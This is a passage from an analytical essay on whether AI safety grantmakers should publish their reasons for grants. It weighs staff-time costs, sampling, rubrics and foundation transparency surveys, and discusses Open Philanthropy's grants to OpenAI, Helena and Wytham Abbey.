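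A grantmaker who gives out $30 million a year over 2,000 working hours moves $15,000 an hour, so a rationale that took 20 of those hours would delay $300,000 in grants. The funder can still give that money later. If a year's delay destroys a tenth of its value, each hour costs $1,500, and if delay destroys all of it, each hour costs $15,000. Open Philanthropy's use of other staff for public write-ups suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which a writer paid $100 an hour does 18 of the 20 hours and the grantmaker spends two on briefing and review. The table shows the chance of a correction needed to justify the staff time in each case, again assuming that a correction raises the grant's value by half.

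| Price of the 20 hours | Cost of the rationale | Chance needed on a $30,000 grant | Chance needed on a $3 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | $2,000 | 13% | 0.13% |
| 18 hours at $100, 2 hours at $1,500 | $4,800 | 32% | 0.32% |
| $1,500 an hour | $30,000 | More than 100% | 2% |
| $15,000 an hour | $300,000 | More than 100% | 20% |

If grantmakers' time costs $1,500 an hour, a 20-hour rationale for a $30,000 grant costs as much as the grant, and no correction of this size could justify it. A $3 million grant is a closer call at the highest rate, $15,000 an hour. Even that rate makes little difference for the largest grants. A rationale for the $160 million given to Resolution would need less than a 0.4% chance of leading to a correction to be worth writing. Staff time is therefore a good reason not to write full rationales for hundreds of small grants, but a poor reason to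 publish only one sentence about a very large one, though the funder may have other reasons for doing so.

The highest prices put on staff time are also open to doubt. Both lukeprog and Hazell were trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. A commenter on lukeprog's post, who had been a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the shortage hard to understand. The fund's evaluators investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, and the commenter could name five established organizations that might each use another $10 million well.

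lukeprog replied that some organizations wanted money from other funders, some could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some were in a queue that the staff had no time to work through. Probably most of the time gained from new hires on his team would go into strategy and into finding founders for organizations that didn't exist yet, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. This supports his claim that the staff were busy. It also means that an extra hour may move much less than $15,000, though the grants it leads to may be better.

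Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed, was skeptical for a different reason. He wrote in the fund's closing announcement that he did not think "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck to spending billions of dollars well. He put more weight on the community's ability to notice important considerations that others underrated and to act on them. He also worried that full-time grantmakers had too little contact with technical work and with building organizations to develop deep views of their own. If he is right, an hour spent writing down an argument and showing it to people who do that work costs less than the dollar figures suggest, and may be worth more.

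### Cheaper forms of disclosure

Most critics of Open Philanthropy's short entries asked for something smaller than the 20-hour rationale. Grilo suggested more than one paragraph for large grants, for example those of at least $1 million. Staff would then not have to write up small grants, where the break-even chance is highest. They would still have to check the text for large grants and agree on it with the grantee, but there would be less text to check. The rule suits Coefficient Giving, whose public AI safety grants averaged nearly $1.8 million in 2025. A $1 million threshold would cover few or none of the Transformative AI Fund's grants, since the fund expects to make few above $300,000.

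Grilo wanted EA Funds to publish between a few paragraphs and one page on more of its grants. The average entry in its database was about 14 words long. Linchuan Zhang, by then one of the few people at EA Funds writing publicly, replied that he didn't want to write 500 to 1,000 pages a year and didn't think it was the best use of his time. He asked which of his other posts he should drop. He and Grilo partly misunderstood each other, because Grilo had compared EA Funds with Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts a handful of charities a year and writes reports dozens of pages long on them. Grilo later said he had never meant EA Funds to match those reports.

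If a few paragraphs on each grant took three hours to write, LTFF would have needed 789 hours to cover its 263 grants. That is 15% of the time for full rationales, but still more than a year's work for a manager working ten hours a week. At $100 an hour, the break-even chance on a $30,000 grant would fall to 2%.

Jason proposed explaining a random sample of about 10% of grants, chosen after the decisions. For LTFF this would have meant about 26 rationales and 520 hours of work. Sampling would cut every burden by nine-tenths, including the time of grantees and the work of answering critics. Readers would have no chance of finding a mistake in the other grants, but they could still judge the fund's usual standard, which may be what most of its donors want to know. If one grant in ten had a flaw that showed up in the written reasons, a sample of 26 would include at least one such grant about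 94% of the time. Grilo thought a sample would have more than half the value of detailed write-ups for every grant.

Grilo and Jason disagreed about how to draw the sample. Grilo wanted each grant's chance of selection to be proportional to its size, since otherwise the sample might consist mainly of small grants that revealed little about where the money went. Jason preferred something between equal and proportional odds, so that grantmakers couldn't tell in advance which grants were likely to escape attention. Either kind of random draw has an advantage over the "representative" grants in the 2016 policy and in the Transformative AI Fund's plans, because staff can't pick the grants that make them look good.

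Funders can avoid most of the writing by publishing extracts from applications. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, wrote that Manifund's public applications contained about 70% of the grantmaker's context. He guessed that at least 80% of applications in the effective altruism movement would be suitable for posting, and thought that posting them would benefit other grantmakers for little effort. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 234 grants by Manifund in 2025 and one full-time member of staff, who could not have written a long explanation for each grant.

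But the application contains the applicant's case for the project, and the missing 30% includes the grantmaker's own judgment and doubts. Someone also has to remove confidential parts and get permission to publish. Open Philanthropy used to publish applications from some grantees, and at least in its animal welfare program, grantees responded by leaving things out or writing a second version for the public. That moved part of the work to the grantees. A funder could include its own judgment and doubts with little extra work by adding two or three sentences to each extract, as many of Manifund's regrantors do.

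AI-assisted drafting is the newest of these options. A grantmaker usually has to write a recommendation for colleagues anyway, and a language model can turn it into a readable public draft in minutes. This removes most of the work done by the separate writer Open Philanthropy added in 2016. While arguing with Grilo about word counts, Zhang objected that it is easy to write thousands of uninformative words, "especially in the age of LLMs" (large language models), so a funder could publish much longer entries without readers learning any more.

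A model's draft of the rationale can only be as good as the internal recommendation it is based on. If the grantmaker approved a project after two good conversations and wrote one line about them, the model has only that line, and anything it adds will probably be a plausible argument that played no part in the decision. The grantmaker therefore still has to check that the reasons are the real ones, and the grantee still has to see the text. If the grantmaker's share takes one hour at $1,500, the rationale needs a 10% chance of leading to a correction on a $30,000 grant to justify that cost, and a 0.1% chance on a $3 million one.

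## The practice of conventional foundations

Large foundations outside AI safety usually publish their goals, their rules for applicants and a list of whom they funded. They seldom publish why they chose one applicant over another or what went wrong afterward. Those who hold the third position think it is acceptable for AI safety funders to do the same. Conventional foundations also cite a lack of staff time, but their defenders argue on principle as well, saying that a private funder owes the public no explanation and may do better work without giving one.

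### What foundations publish

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), an American nonprofit that surveys funders and their grantees, has produced most of the evidence on what conventional foundations publish. Buteau, Glickman and colleagues (2016), in *Sharing What Matters*, checked the websites of 73 foundations for 60 kinds of information. Of the sites, 89% gave the foundation's goals, 86% its current priorities and 75% its criteria for selecting grantees. Many also listed grantees and amounts. But only 21% covered which strategies had or had not worked, and 5% shared lessons from projects that had failed.

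Buteau and colleagues do not report how many foundations explain individual grants. The belief that few do is therefore based on general experience of the field, supported indirectly by the figures on failure. The 73 foundations had also commissioned CEP to survey their grantees, so they probably cared more than most foundations about what outsiders thought of them.

Many foundations publish much less. Camarena (2022), in *GlassPockets at sunset*, reported that only about 10% of foundations had a website, and that more than a third of those with over $100 million in assets had none. Her organization, Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, was closing a twelve-year project to encourage funders to publish more, which had attracted 112 participants. Camarena argued that foundations with endowments are under little pressure to be open because they don't have to raise money, sell anything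 or win votes.

In Britain, researchers grade 100 foundations a year on diversity, accountability and transparency, using only public information. *The Foundation Practice Rating 2024* (Friends Provident Foundation, 2024) found that 99 of the 100 gave some information about whom or what they had funded, but only 16 published an analysis of their own effectiveness. A systematic survey of grantees or a tally of how many grants had succeeded qualified as an analysis, but stories about successful grantees did not, because a grantee may succeed despite its funder.

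Sixty-three foundations received the top grade for transparency, so at least 47 of them published no such analysis. The Walcot Educational Foundation, which got the top grade overall, said it scored each grant on how well it met its objectives, but it didn't publish the scores, even as totals.

The newest results are similar. According to Civil Society's *Grantmakers show progress but remain behind on diversity, research finds* (2026), 57 foundations got the top grade for transparency and 13 for accountability, while 21 had no website. Two years earlier, 63 got the top grade for transparency and 17 for accountability, while 13 had no website. This doesn't show that practice got worse, because the rating now samples a wider range of funders, as UK Community Foundations' *FPR results 2025-2026* (2026) explains. More foundations got the top overall grade in 2026 than in any earlier year.

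Even a current grant listing is less common than one might expect. Lewis (2025), in *Promises Versus Progress*, reviewed 26 foundations for the campaign group Publish What You Fund. All had signed a public statement in 2022 committing them to send money as directly as possible to local organizations. In January 2025, only eight kept a public database that gave recipients, amounts and durations and included at least some grants from 2024. Since signing, only one had reported what share of its money went to local groups, and it did so on social media.

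Lewis chose these foundations because they had signed the pledge, so they don't represent foundations in general. But outsiders could hardly check whether they kept the pledge without grant data, which most of them didn't supply. Compared with that, the brief listings on Coefficient Giving's website are fairly good practice.

### What grantees and chief executives say

Nonprofits that receive foundation money want more information than this. In *Foundation Transparency*, Brock, Buteau and Gopal (2013) surveyed 297 leaders of nonprofits that had received money from large foundations, and 138 replied. Of those, 80% wanted foundations to be more open about how they select grantees, and 88% wanted to hear more about what had been tried and had not worked. The leaders could easily have asked for more of everything, but 60% were satisfied with the information they got about whom to contact.

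The leaders' reasons were mostly practical. One executive director spent 40% of their working time on grant applications and expected clearer selection rules to save some of that time. Only 29% of the leaders said they clearly understood how foundations used the information they had to provide.

For a 2016 study, Buteau and colleagues surveyed the chief executives of American foundations that gave at least $5 million a year, and 145 of 459 replied. Three-quarters of those who replied thought their own foundation was not open enough. Sixty-nine percent believed that being open about what had worked could make a foundation significantly more effective, but only 46% described their own as very or extremely open about it. Fewer than a third said their foundation was that open about what had not worked.

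When CEP asked foundations what kept them from being more open, 31% chose staff time and 25% a cautious board. Twenty-two percent worried that revealing information about projects could put grantees at risk, and 19% that grantees could lose other funders' support if accounts of failure were shared. Only 6% worried that opponents would learn too much. These answers probably make foundations look more open than they are, since those that care about openness may have been more likely to reply. Buteau acknowledged this possible bias in an interview for Candid's *Transparency Chat* and said CEP had no reliable way to measure it.

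CEP returned to the subject of failure two years later in *Understanding & Sharing What Works* (Buteau and Glickman 2018), which drew on a survey of 119 chief executives and interviews with 41. Nearly 60% of those surveyed said their foundation publicly shared at least some of what it knew about what was not working. That is far more than the 5% of websites with lessons from failed projects. The samples and questions differ, and foundations also share lessons at conferences and in reports, but some chief executives may have overstated how much their foundations share.

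The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018) gives the best-known number from this study, that 37% of chief executives hesitate to share information about mistakes or failures. Buteau and Glickman instead report that more than a third of chief executives said foundations don't share more because they are hesitant to reveal failures. That is a view about the field, and possibly also a confession. The figure may come from the interviews, which covered the sharing of failures, rather than from the larger survey, since 15 of the 41 interviewees would be 37%.

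Either way, when foundations keep quiet about what isn't working, others can repeat their mistakes. Only 6% of the 119 chief executives surveyed said they knew quite a bit about what was not working at other foundations with similar goals. A foundation may be able to share its failures without embarrassing anyone. Buteau said in the interview with Candid that the foundations she had found discussing failures did so without naming grantees. The City Bridge Trust in London, for example, reported that refurbishing buildings for disabled people was always stressful for the organizations it funded, and that some buildings ended up less accessible than they had hoped.

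These surveys are weaker evidence for publishing grant rationales than they may seem. Nonprofit leaders were asking for openness toward their own organizations, which a funder can provide in a phone call. In 2016, CEP also had ratings from 15,167 grantees of 74 foundations (a 64% response rate). Grantees who rated their funder as more transparent reported a better relationship with it, and transparency ratings predicted the relationship better than anything else CEP asked about. But the amount of information on a foundation's website did not correlate with how transparent its grantees thought it was.

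Most foundations also don't see the public as their main audience. Among chief executives of independent foundations, 95% thought it very important to be transparent with grantees, but only 45% thought the same about transparency with the general public. Small donors to a pooled fund gain little from openness toward grantees.

### The argument for discretion

John Tyler, the general counsel of the Kauffman Foundation, has made the best-known case that foundations may keep their reasons to themselves. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Applaud Transparency, but Most Don’t Practice It, Study Says* (2016), he says that foundations have no obligation to reveal more about their operations than American tax rules require. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a donor network on whose board he sat, accepts that the government has a legitimate interest in making sure foundations pursue charitable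 purposes. In its view, the government may require the information needed to check this, but any further disclosure should be voluntary.

In a 2013 monograph quoted by Buteau and colleagues, Tyler wrote that each foundation should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of more disclosure in light of its own purposes and circumstances. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations have a responsibility to ask whether openness would help or hurt their work, and that people too often treat transparency as an end in itself. The law doesn't require a foundation to publish its reasons for a grant, but one that follows Tyler's advice still has to consider how publishing them would affect its programs, grantees and reputation, and it may well decide to publish.

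Discretion can have benefits. Friends Provident Foundation, which started the British rating to make foundations more open, acknowledges that independence lets foundations support important but unpopular causes, and that privacy can attract money from people who dislike publicity. The head of one foundation told CEP anonymously that people were more candid when they didn't know how much money it had.

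Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, is better known as a critic of foundations, but he also defends them. In *Just Giving* (2018), he describes a large foundation as a form of private power in tension with democracy, because neither customers nor voters can hold it to account. He argues that this lack of accountability also suits foundations to work that companies and elected governments do badly. A foundation can pay for a risky social experiment that may take decades to succeed or fail, while a company needs a return and a politician needs results before the next election.

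This defense covers only foundations that use their freedom to fund risky, long-term experiments. Reich also sees these experiments as a service to the public. When one succeeds, he thinks the foundation should offer it to the wider society, which can then decide, usually through government, whether to adopt it on a large scale.

AI safety funders meet the first condition better than most foundations. They pay for research whose value may not be clear for many years, and much of it had little public or commercial support when they began. The second condition is harder to meet, because society can't learn from an experiment unless somebody reports the result. Researchers usually publish their successes, but when a grant leads to nothing, often only the funder and the grantee know. To tell whether a disappointing result counts against the original idea, outsiders also need some record of what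 the funder expected, and those expectations are a large part of a grant rationale.

Reich's argument supports a foundation's freedom to decide without outside approval. A foundation can publish its reasons and keep that freedom, because critics can't cancel a grant. The argument supports secrecy only with the added empirical claim that criticism would make the staff more timid.

Critics of discretion usually begin with foundations' tax advantages. Fay Twersky, then at the Hewlett Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations have a moral duty to be more open than the law requires, because they are tax-exempt and their donors can deduct what they give. Friends Provident Foundation likewise argues that taxpayers in effect support foundations, which answer mainly to their own boards.

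The tax argument alone doesn't establish a duty to explain grants. Someone who gives $100 to a food bank may also get a deduction, and nobody expects them to publish their reasons. The subsidy entitles the public to know that the money went to a charitable purpose, and Tyler's side already accepts that.

The argument from power is stronger. Friends Provident Foundation points out that applicants can rarely question a funder's practices, and that grantees often hide their real opinions for fear of losing support. A small donor has no such power over anyone. On this view, a funder's duty to explain itself grows with its share of the field, so it is strongest for Coefficient Giving and fairly weak for a regrantor with a small budget.

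### Written criteria and scoring rubrics

Many conventional foundations are more open with applicants than AI safety funders are. They tell applicants in advance what they are looking for, and some explain their refusals in private. The chief executives surveyed for the 2016 study gave their foundations 4.2 out of 5 for openness about application criteria, compared with 3.0 for what had not worked. City Bridge Foundation offers webinars and calls to help organizations decide whether to apply. The Baptist Healing Trust, a small health funder in Tennessee, invites declined applicants to ask its program officers how to improve.

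Jason Green-Lowe argued in June 2025 that AI safety funders should copy this part of conventional practice and go further. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that suspended its work after the main AI safety funders turned it down, and he published their rejection letters. He therefore had a personal stake in the question, but he also had relevant experience from five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties.

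HomeBase scored every application on a written rubric, a list of criteria with a fixed number of points for each. For example, a housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where no number was available, the rubric described the desired result in detail and split it into parts, which independent judges scored. HomeBase averaged the judges' ratings, ranked the applications by total score and published the scores. Federal law required this procedure, but Green-Lowe says that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations also found it normal.

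Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to write down their goals, give each one a weight and score every application against them. A grantmaker who thought the total was wrong could overrule it, but would have to explain why in writing. Green-Lowe expected this rubric to help applicants plan their work or decide not to apply. He also expected it to improve the funders' decisions, because a grantmaker who now favors a familiar kind of project without noticing would have to enter a score they knew to be false, which most people who work for charities would be unwilling to do.

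AI safety funders have judged applications using something between a rubric and pure intuition. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but it gave them no weights and said that it judged applications holistically. LTFF used numerical scores without criteria, so even applicants who knew the score needed for approval didn't know what would earn it. The manager in charge of an application scored it from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved it if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point.

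One LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that he doubted any functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and that LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. Green-Lowe could answer the first point with rubrics from several conventional funders. It is less clear how common such rubrics are, because the selection criteria that CEP found on three-quarters of websites may be simple rules about who can apply. He replied to the second point that each manager could publish their own criteria.

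#### Would applicants game a rubric?

Another grantmaker raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If a funder judged an advocacy group by how many meetings it held with congressional staff, the group could arrange hundreds of meetings with staff who have no influence.

Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total reasonably approximated what it wanted. Restaurants know what food inspectors check, but the easiest way to pass is usually to clean the kitchen. He thought that gaming a five-page rubric would rarely be worth the trouble for a million-dollar grant, though it might be for a billion-dollar one. A grantmaker who noticed the gaming could still overrule the score.

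This reply works well for shelters and restaurants, where an inspector can see the beds or the kitchen, but AI safety grants are harder to assess. Green-Lowe himself argued that funders in AI governance get very little feedback about which grants succeed, and that citations are a poor guide to whether a paper made anyone safer. Without that feedback, a funder can't easily find out whether its criteria track what it cares about, or whether high-scoring applicants have merely learned to write the right kind of application. Letting grantmakers overrule the score limits the damage, but the more often they do so, the less applicants can learn from the rubric.

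The difficulty affects some criteria more than others. A funder can specify and check that an applicant has a named person responsible for security, or has finished two earlier projects on time, but it can't do the same for a "promising research direction". Green-Lowe would probably answer that a grantmaker who relies on an impression of promise should at least have to give it a written score, so that colleagues can compare scores across applications.

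A rubric also wouldn't settle his main complaint, that AI safety funders give too much to research and too little to political advocacy. Suppose that a funder scores applicants from 0 to 10 on rigor and on political influence. A research group gets 9 and 3, and an advocacy group gets 4 and 8. If rigor has weight *w* and influence has weight 1 − *w*, their totals are

research: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

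advocacy: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is one half, and the research group wins at any higher weight. Grantmakers who prefer research would probably choose a higher weight, so the rubric would reproduce their preference. But if they published the weights, Green-Lowe could see the preference and argue against it. He did this with Ability Central, a funder of disability projects, whose rubric he thought gave far too many points for having disabled people in leadership and too few for showing that a project was needed. He could make this criticism only because the points were public.

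### Criteria and reasons

A funder that publishes criteria says before a decision what it intends to value, while one that publishes reasons explains afterward why it made a particular grant. A funder can do either without the other. A foundation with a detailed public rubric may never explain a single grant, and in 2019 Habryka wrote entries explaining 23 grants in a round without a scoring scheme.

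Public criteria and written rationales also expose different mistakes. Public criteria let outsiders object to the funder's values, as Green-Lowe did, but not to its judgment of a particular applicant. Readers of a rubric with 20 points for research quality would not have learned that Habryka doubted Alex Turner's line of research and relied on other people's opinion of it. A rationale reveals that kind of judgment. But the funder writes it after deciding, and can stress whatever favors the grant. Criteria published in advance make this harder, since readers can ask why track record counted for one applicant and not for another.

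For a fund that makes many small grants, scoring applications against criteria also takes less work than writing full rationales. Green-Lowe estimated that a funder giving more than $100 million a year could spend about half a percent of that on designing and explaining rubrics, enough for a couple of full-time employees. Most of the design work doesn't have to be repeated for each grant. If LTFF's managers had spent fifteen minutes scoring each of the 878 applications they received in the year to March 2023, they would have needed about 220 hours, compared with 5,260 for full rationales.

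The fifteen-minute figure is a guess that assumes the manager has already investigated the application. But applicants, even those the fund declined, would get much of what they ask for. Donors would get less, because they couldn't judge from a list of criteria and weights whether the managers applied it well.

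## Whether published reasons hold funders to account and help small donors

People who want funders to publish their reasons as well as their criteria usually argue that reasons let outsiders notice favoritism, conflicts of interest and drift from the funder's stated aims. They usually also argue that published reasons guide small donors who can't question a grantmaker in person.

Three Open Philanthropy grants help to test whether published reasons hold funders to account. When outsiders questioned each grant, Open Philanthropy had published a full rationale for the one to OpenAI, two sentences on the one to Helena and nothing on the funding of Wytham Abbey. Only the OpenAI grant was specifically about AI, but the same organization made all three.

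### OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained on the grant page that the case depended more on a partnership than on the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. The staff thought that if AI transformed society within twenty years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and they wanted to be close enough to influence it. They also recorded an old disagreement over OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought could reduce or increase the risks.

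Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates for a partnership, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Near the end of the page, they disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A careful reader could see from the two passages that at least two of the advisors worked for the lab that was getting the money. Without the published reasons, nobody outside would have known that the advisors' views counted for so much, and the advisors would have sounded like independent experts if Open Philanthropy hadn't also disclosed these ties.

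The page didn't show whether the ties had influenced the decision, and Open Philanthropy had also consulted other AI labs and safety organizations. There is no sign that publication changed the grant, but it did start a discussion. Naik's *Open Philanthropy Project* lists a post of his about the grant from March 31, 2017, and another from August 30 about a change in the funder's disclosure policy.

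Under the new policy, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to infringe unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant. The disclosure about OpenAI is still on the website.

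The privacy objection is reasonable, since few people would want their employer to publish whom they live with. Grant investigators still have to disclose their relationships to the people who approve grants, who can judge them better than strangers can. But internal disclosure works less well when the person with the ties runs the organization, as Karnofsky did. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now has its legal team recommend a remedy, which can be an independent reviewer or the investigator's withdrawal. Outsiders can read these rules, but for most grants they can't see whether anyone had a conflict or what the staff did about it.

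A funder could publish what kind of relationship created a conflict of interest, and how it handled the conflict, without naming anyone. Some regrantors already disclose more than that in a single sentence. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 through Manifund to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, the public comment mentioned that Mangla's employer had been working with Lightcone on new projects.

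The OpenAI page also gave outsiders a standard for judging the grant later, since Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky partly answered this question. They wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that a board member's effect was hard to establish and there might be legal limits on what anyone could share. The commenter was almost certain that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and thought it would probably just have had to raise money sooner.

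Another commenter wasn't convinced, and imagined frontier research as drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance per draw of a breakthrough that attracts investors. The grant would then pay for 30 draws, which would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. The commenter accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to far more money than the grant. The commenters didn't settle the matter, but they could argue about it in some detail because the grant's amount, term and purpose were public.

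### Helena

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Helena, an organization with a nonprofit and a for-profit side. Open Philanthropy's *Helena health security policy* explains only that the money would support Helena's work on health security policy, which fell within the focus area of biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

A reader who sometimes browsed foundations' grant databases noticed the entry and posted *Questions about OP grant to Helena* on the EA Forum in 2023. The reader, whom Open Philanthropy had once turned down for a job, could find no record of Helena working on health security and worried about nepotism. They asked what the money would pay for, why Helena was the best recipient and whether people at the two organizations had personal ties.

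The grant's investigator, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, replied that there was no conflict of interest and that their only contact with Helena had been three phone calls and some email. They said they had called references about Helena's claims and considered concerns similar to those in the post. Open Philanthropy's standard for funding was lower at the time, and they thought the grant was worth making as a "hits-based bet", one that would probably fail but could achieve a great deal.

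One commenter thought the reply amounted to little more than "I did due diligence", while others pointed out that it described the process. The reply dealt with the question of favoritism about as well as a funder's own word can. But it left out what success would look like and why Helena might achieve it, so readers still couldn't judge whether the grant was a good one.

The missing reasons mattered most for the charge that the funder had drifted from its purpose. A commenter called Jason compared the grant to a child welfare foundation giving money to a senior center. Such a gift might serve the foundation's purpose indirectly, but outsiders can't know that unless the foundation explains how.

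About six months later, another commenter was so pleased with Helena's recent work that they thought it basically justified the grant. They added that a failure would have been weak evidence at best, since most bets of this kind fail. A single failure is indeed weak evidence. If a skilled funder's long shots succeed 10% of the time and an unskilled funder's 2%, one success multiplies the odds that the funder is skilled by five, while one failure reduces them by only 8%. But nineteen failures in a row would divide the odds by about five. Outsiders can count failures only if they know what each grant was meant to achieve, and the entry for Helena didn't include that.

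Someone in the thread suggested that Open Philanthropy keep its short entries and explain a grant more fully only when people raised doubts about it. They could think of only two grants that had recently been questioned this way on the forum, so this would take little staff time. However, it relies on somebody noticing the grant and being willing to complain. One person sent their criticism of Open Philanthropy to a participant privately because they weren't comfortable making it in public. A funder explaining a grant after an accusation is also likely to defend it and mention fewer of the doubts it originally had.

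Coefficient Giving has since moved further from the approach it took with its OpenAI grant. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it produced a page with a brief summary for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025, but now publishes database entries for the vast majority.

### Wytham Abbey

In November 2021 Open Philanthropy agreed to provide most of the money for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that dates from 1480. The Effective Ventures Foundation, the legal home of several effective altruist projects, wanted a venue for workshops and conferences and completed the purchase in April 2022. *The New Yorker* mentioned the house that August, but the public argument began in December, when a critic of effective altruism tweeted about it. Open Philanthropy tried to publish each grant within three months of the first payment, but it had a backlog and had not yet published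 this one.

The tweet led an EA Forum user to ask *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*, and the Open Philanthropy staff member who had investigated the grant answered at length. Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in work on the long-term future, and many said in-person events had strongly influenced them. The team already supported dozens of events a year. Because the foundation could resell the house, the team estimated the real cost in the low millions of pounds or dollars, well below the purchase price. Money had seemed plentiful in 2021, and the team was experimenting with saying yes by default to projects that were ready to start. She regretted that they hadn't thought more about how the purchase would reflect on other people in the movement, and she didn't know whether they would make the grant again.

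She also mentioned she sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation. A commenter who had submitted at least 200 funding bids in twelve years of nonprofit work was astounded that someone could assess a grant of more than £10 million to a charity on whose board they sat, and thought a colleague could easily have done it. Jason replied that she had gained nothing personally and seemed to be on the board as Open Philanthropy's representative. If she had stayed out of the decision, the funder would have lost the inside knowledge she was probably put there to provide. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests they attend as observers instead, though it is unclear whether this exchange influenced that policy.

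The explanation changed the mind of at least one reader, the user who had asked the question. They wrote a month later that they had judged the purchase too quickly and no longer had a strong opinion. But the entry that Open Philanthropy eventually published is much less informative than the forum comment. In a few sentences, it gives the total of £17.3 million, the purpose, and the plan to sell the house if it turned out to be less cost-effective than the alternatives. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* has nearly the same text with a slightly different amount. Someone who finds the grant in a database won't learn about the survey or the estimate of the real cost unless they also find the thread.

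The venue closed in 2024, and the foundation completed the sale in November 2025 for £6 million. Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, had recommended both steps. He wrote that public relations was among his top ten considerations but not his top three. The main problem was that past events had not been worth the running costs under the stricter standard Open Philanthropy had adopted since the purchase. But Alexander Berger, its co-chief executive at the time of the grant, said that he had been wrong not to object, and that the affair made him want a higher bar for spending that could look extravagant. The criticism therefore seems to have affected how the funder thought about appearances more than it affected what happened to the house.

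The investigator's comment also lets outsiders check her estimate. If the foundation spent the whole £17.3 million, the net cost after the sale was about £11 million, well above "the low millions". The comparison is a little unfair, since the grants also covered renovation and running costs. But if the foundation had published only the amount, readers would have known that the house was expensive, but not that the case for buying it relied partly on its resale value, which turned out to be the weak point.

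In two of these cases, suspicion started with a bare fact, reported in a database entry for Helena and a tweet about the purchase of Wytham Abbey. The personal ties became known through disclosures, which a funder can make without explaining a grant. The reasons mattered later, when outsiders tried to work out whether the suspicion was justified. None of the three episodes stopped a grant, so the main effect of publication was that the funder had to answer questions.

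### What a small donor can learn

Small donors can give their money to someone else as well as ask questions, but they have little time to choose. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview offered the fund as a way to support good organizations without investigating them. Someone giving $690 can't sensibly spend a week on the decision, but they might read a few paragraphs of published reasons.

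Those paragraphs can help a donor judge the grantmaker. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had influenced his view "extremely heavily". This may reassure a donor who trusts those colleagues, but a donor who wanted Becker's independent opinion can see that his view was not entirely independent.

A rationale can also show where money is still needed. Donors often worry that a project is short of money because better-informed funders have rejected it. When Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*, he wrote that the project had been left out because of gaps in the existing funding system, so donors didn't need to suspect that others had rejected it for good reasons. Alexandra Bates described Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, as at least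 somewhat short of funding.

Donors can use such comments to support an organization directly. According to Manifund's published figures, the seven largest projects in its 2025 funding cycle raised about $1.17 million in total, of which regrantors gave about $1.04 million, or 89%. Most of the rest went to Lightcone, which was already well known. These figures probably leave out donations through other channels, but they offer little evidence that many small donors were following the regrantors' published reasons.

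Information about funding gaps also goes out of date quickly. In June 2025 Apart urgently asked for money because its funding ended that month. A comment on a public project page can reach donors in time, but a payout report usually can't. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) covered eleven months of grants, so some were almost a year old by the end of that period. Such a report is more useful for judging a fund's managers than for finding a project that needs money now.

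Even an excellent rationale may not show donors what their own money achieved. Longview's fund disclosed that other funders would have supported many of its grantees anyway. A donation to the fund therefore partly frees up money for whatever those funders do next. To judge the donation's effect, the donor also needs to know about those funders' grants, which the reasons for a single grant rarely cover.

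### Relying on an evaluator

During the argument about Helena, Jason suggested that Open Philanthropy could show its private reasons to a few independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers would then tell everyone else only whether the grant was reasonable and whether the secrecy was justified. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, did something similar for whole funds in 2023.

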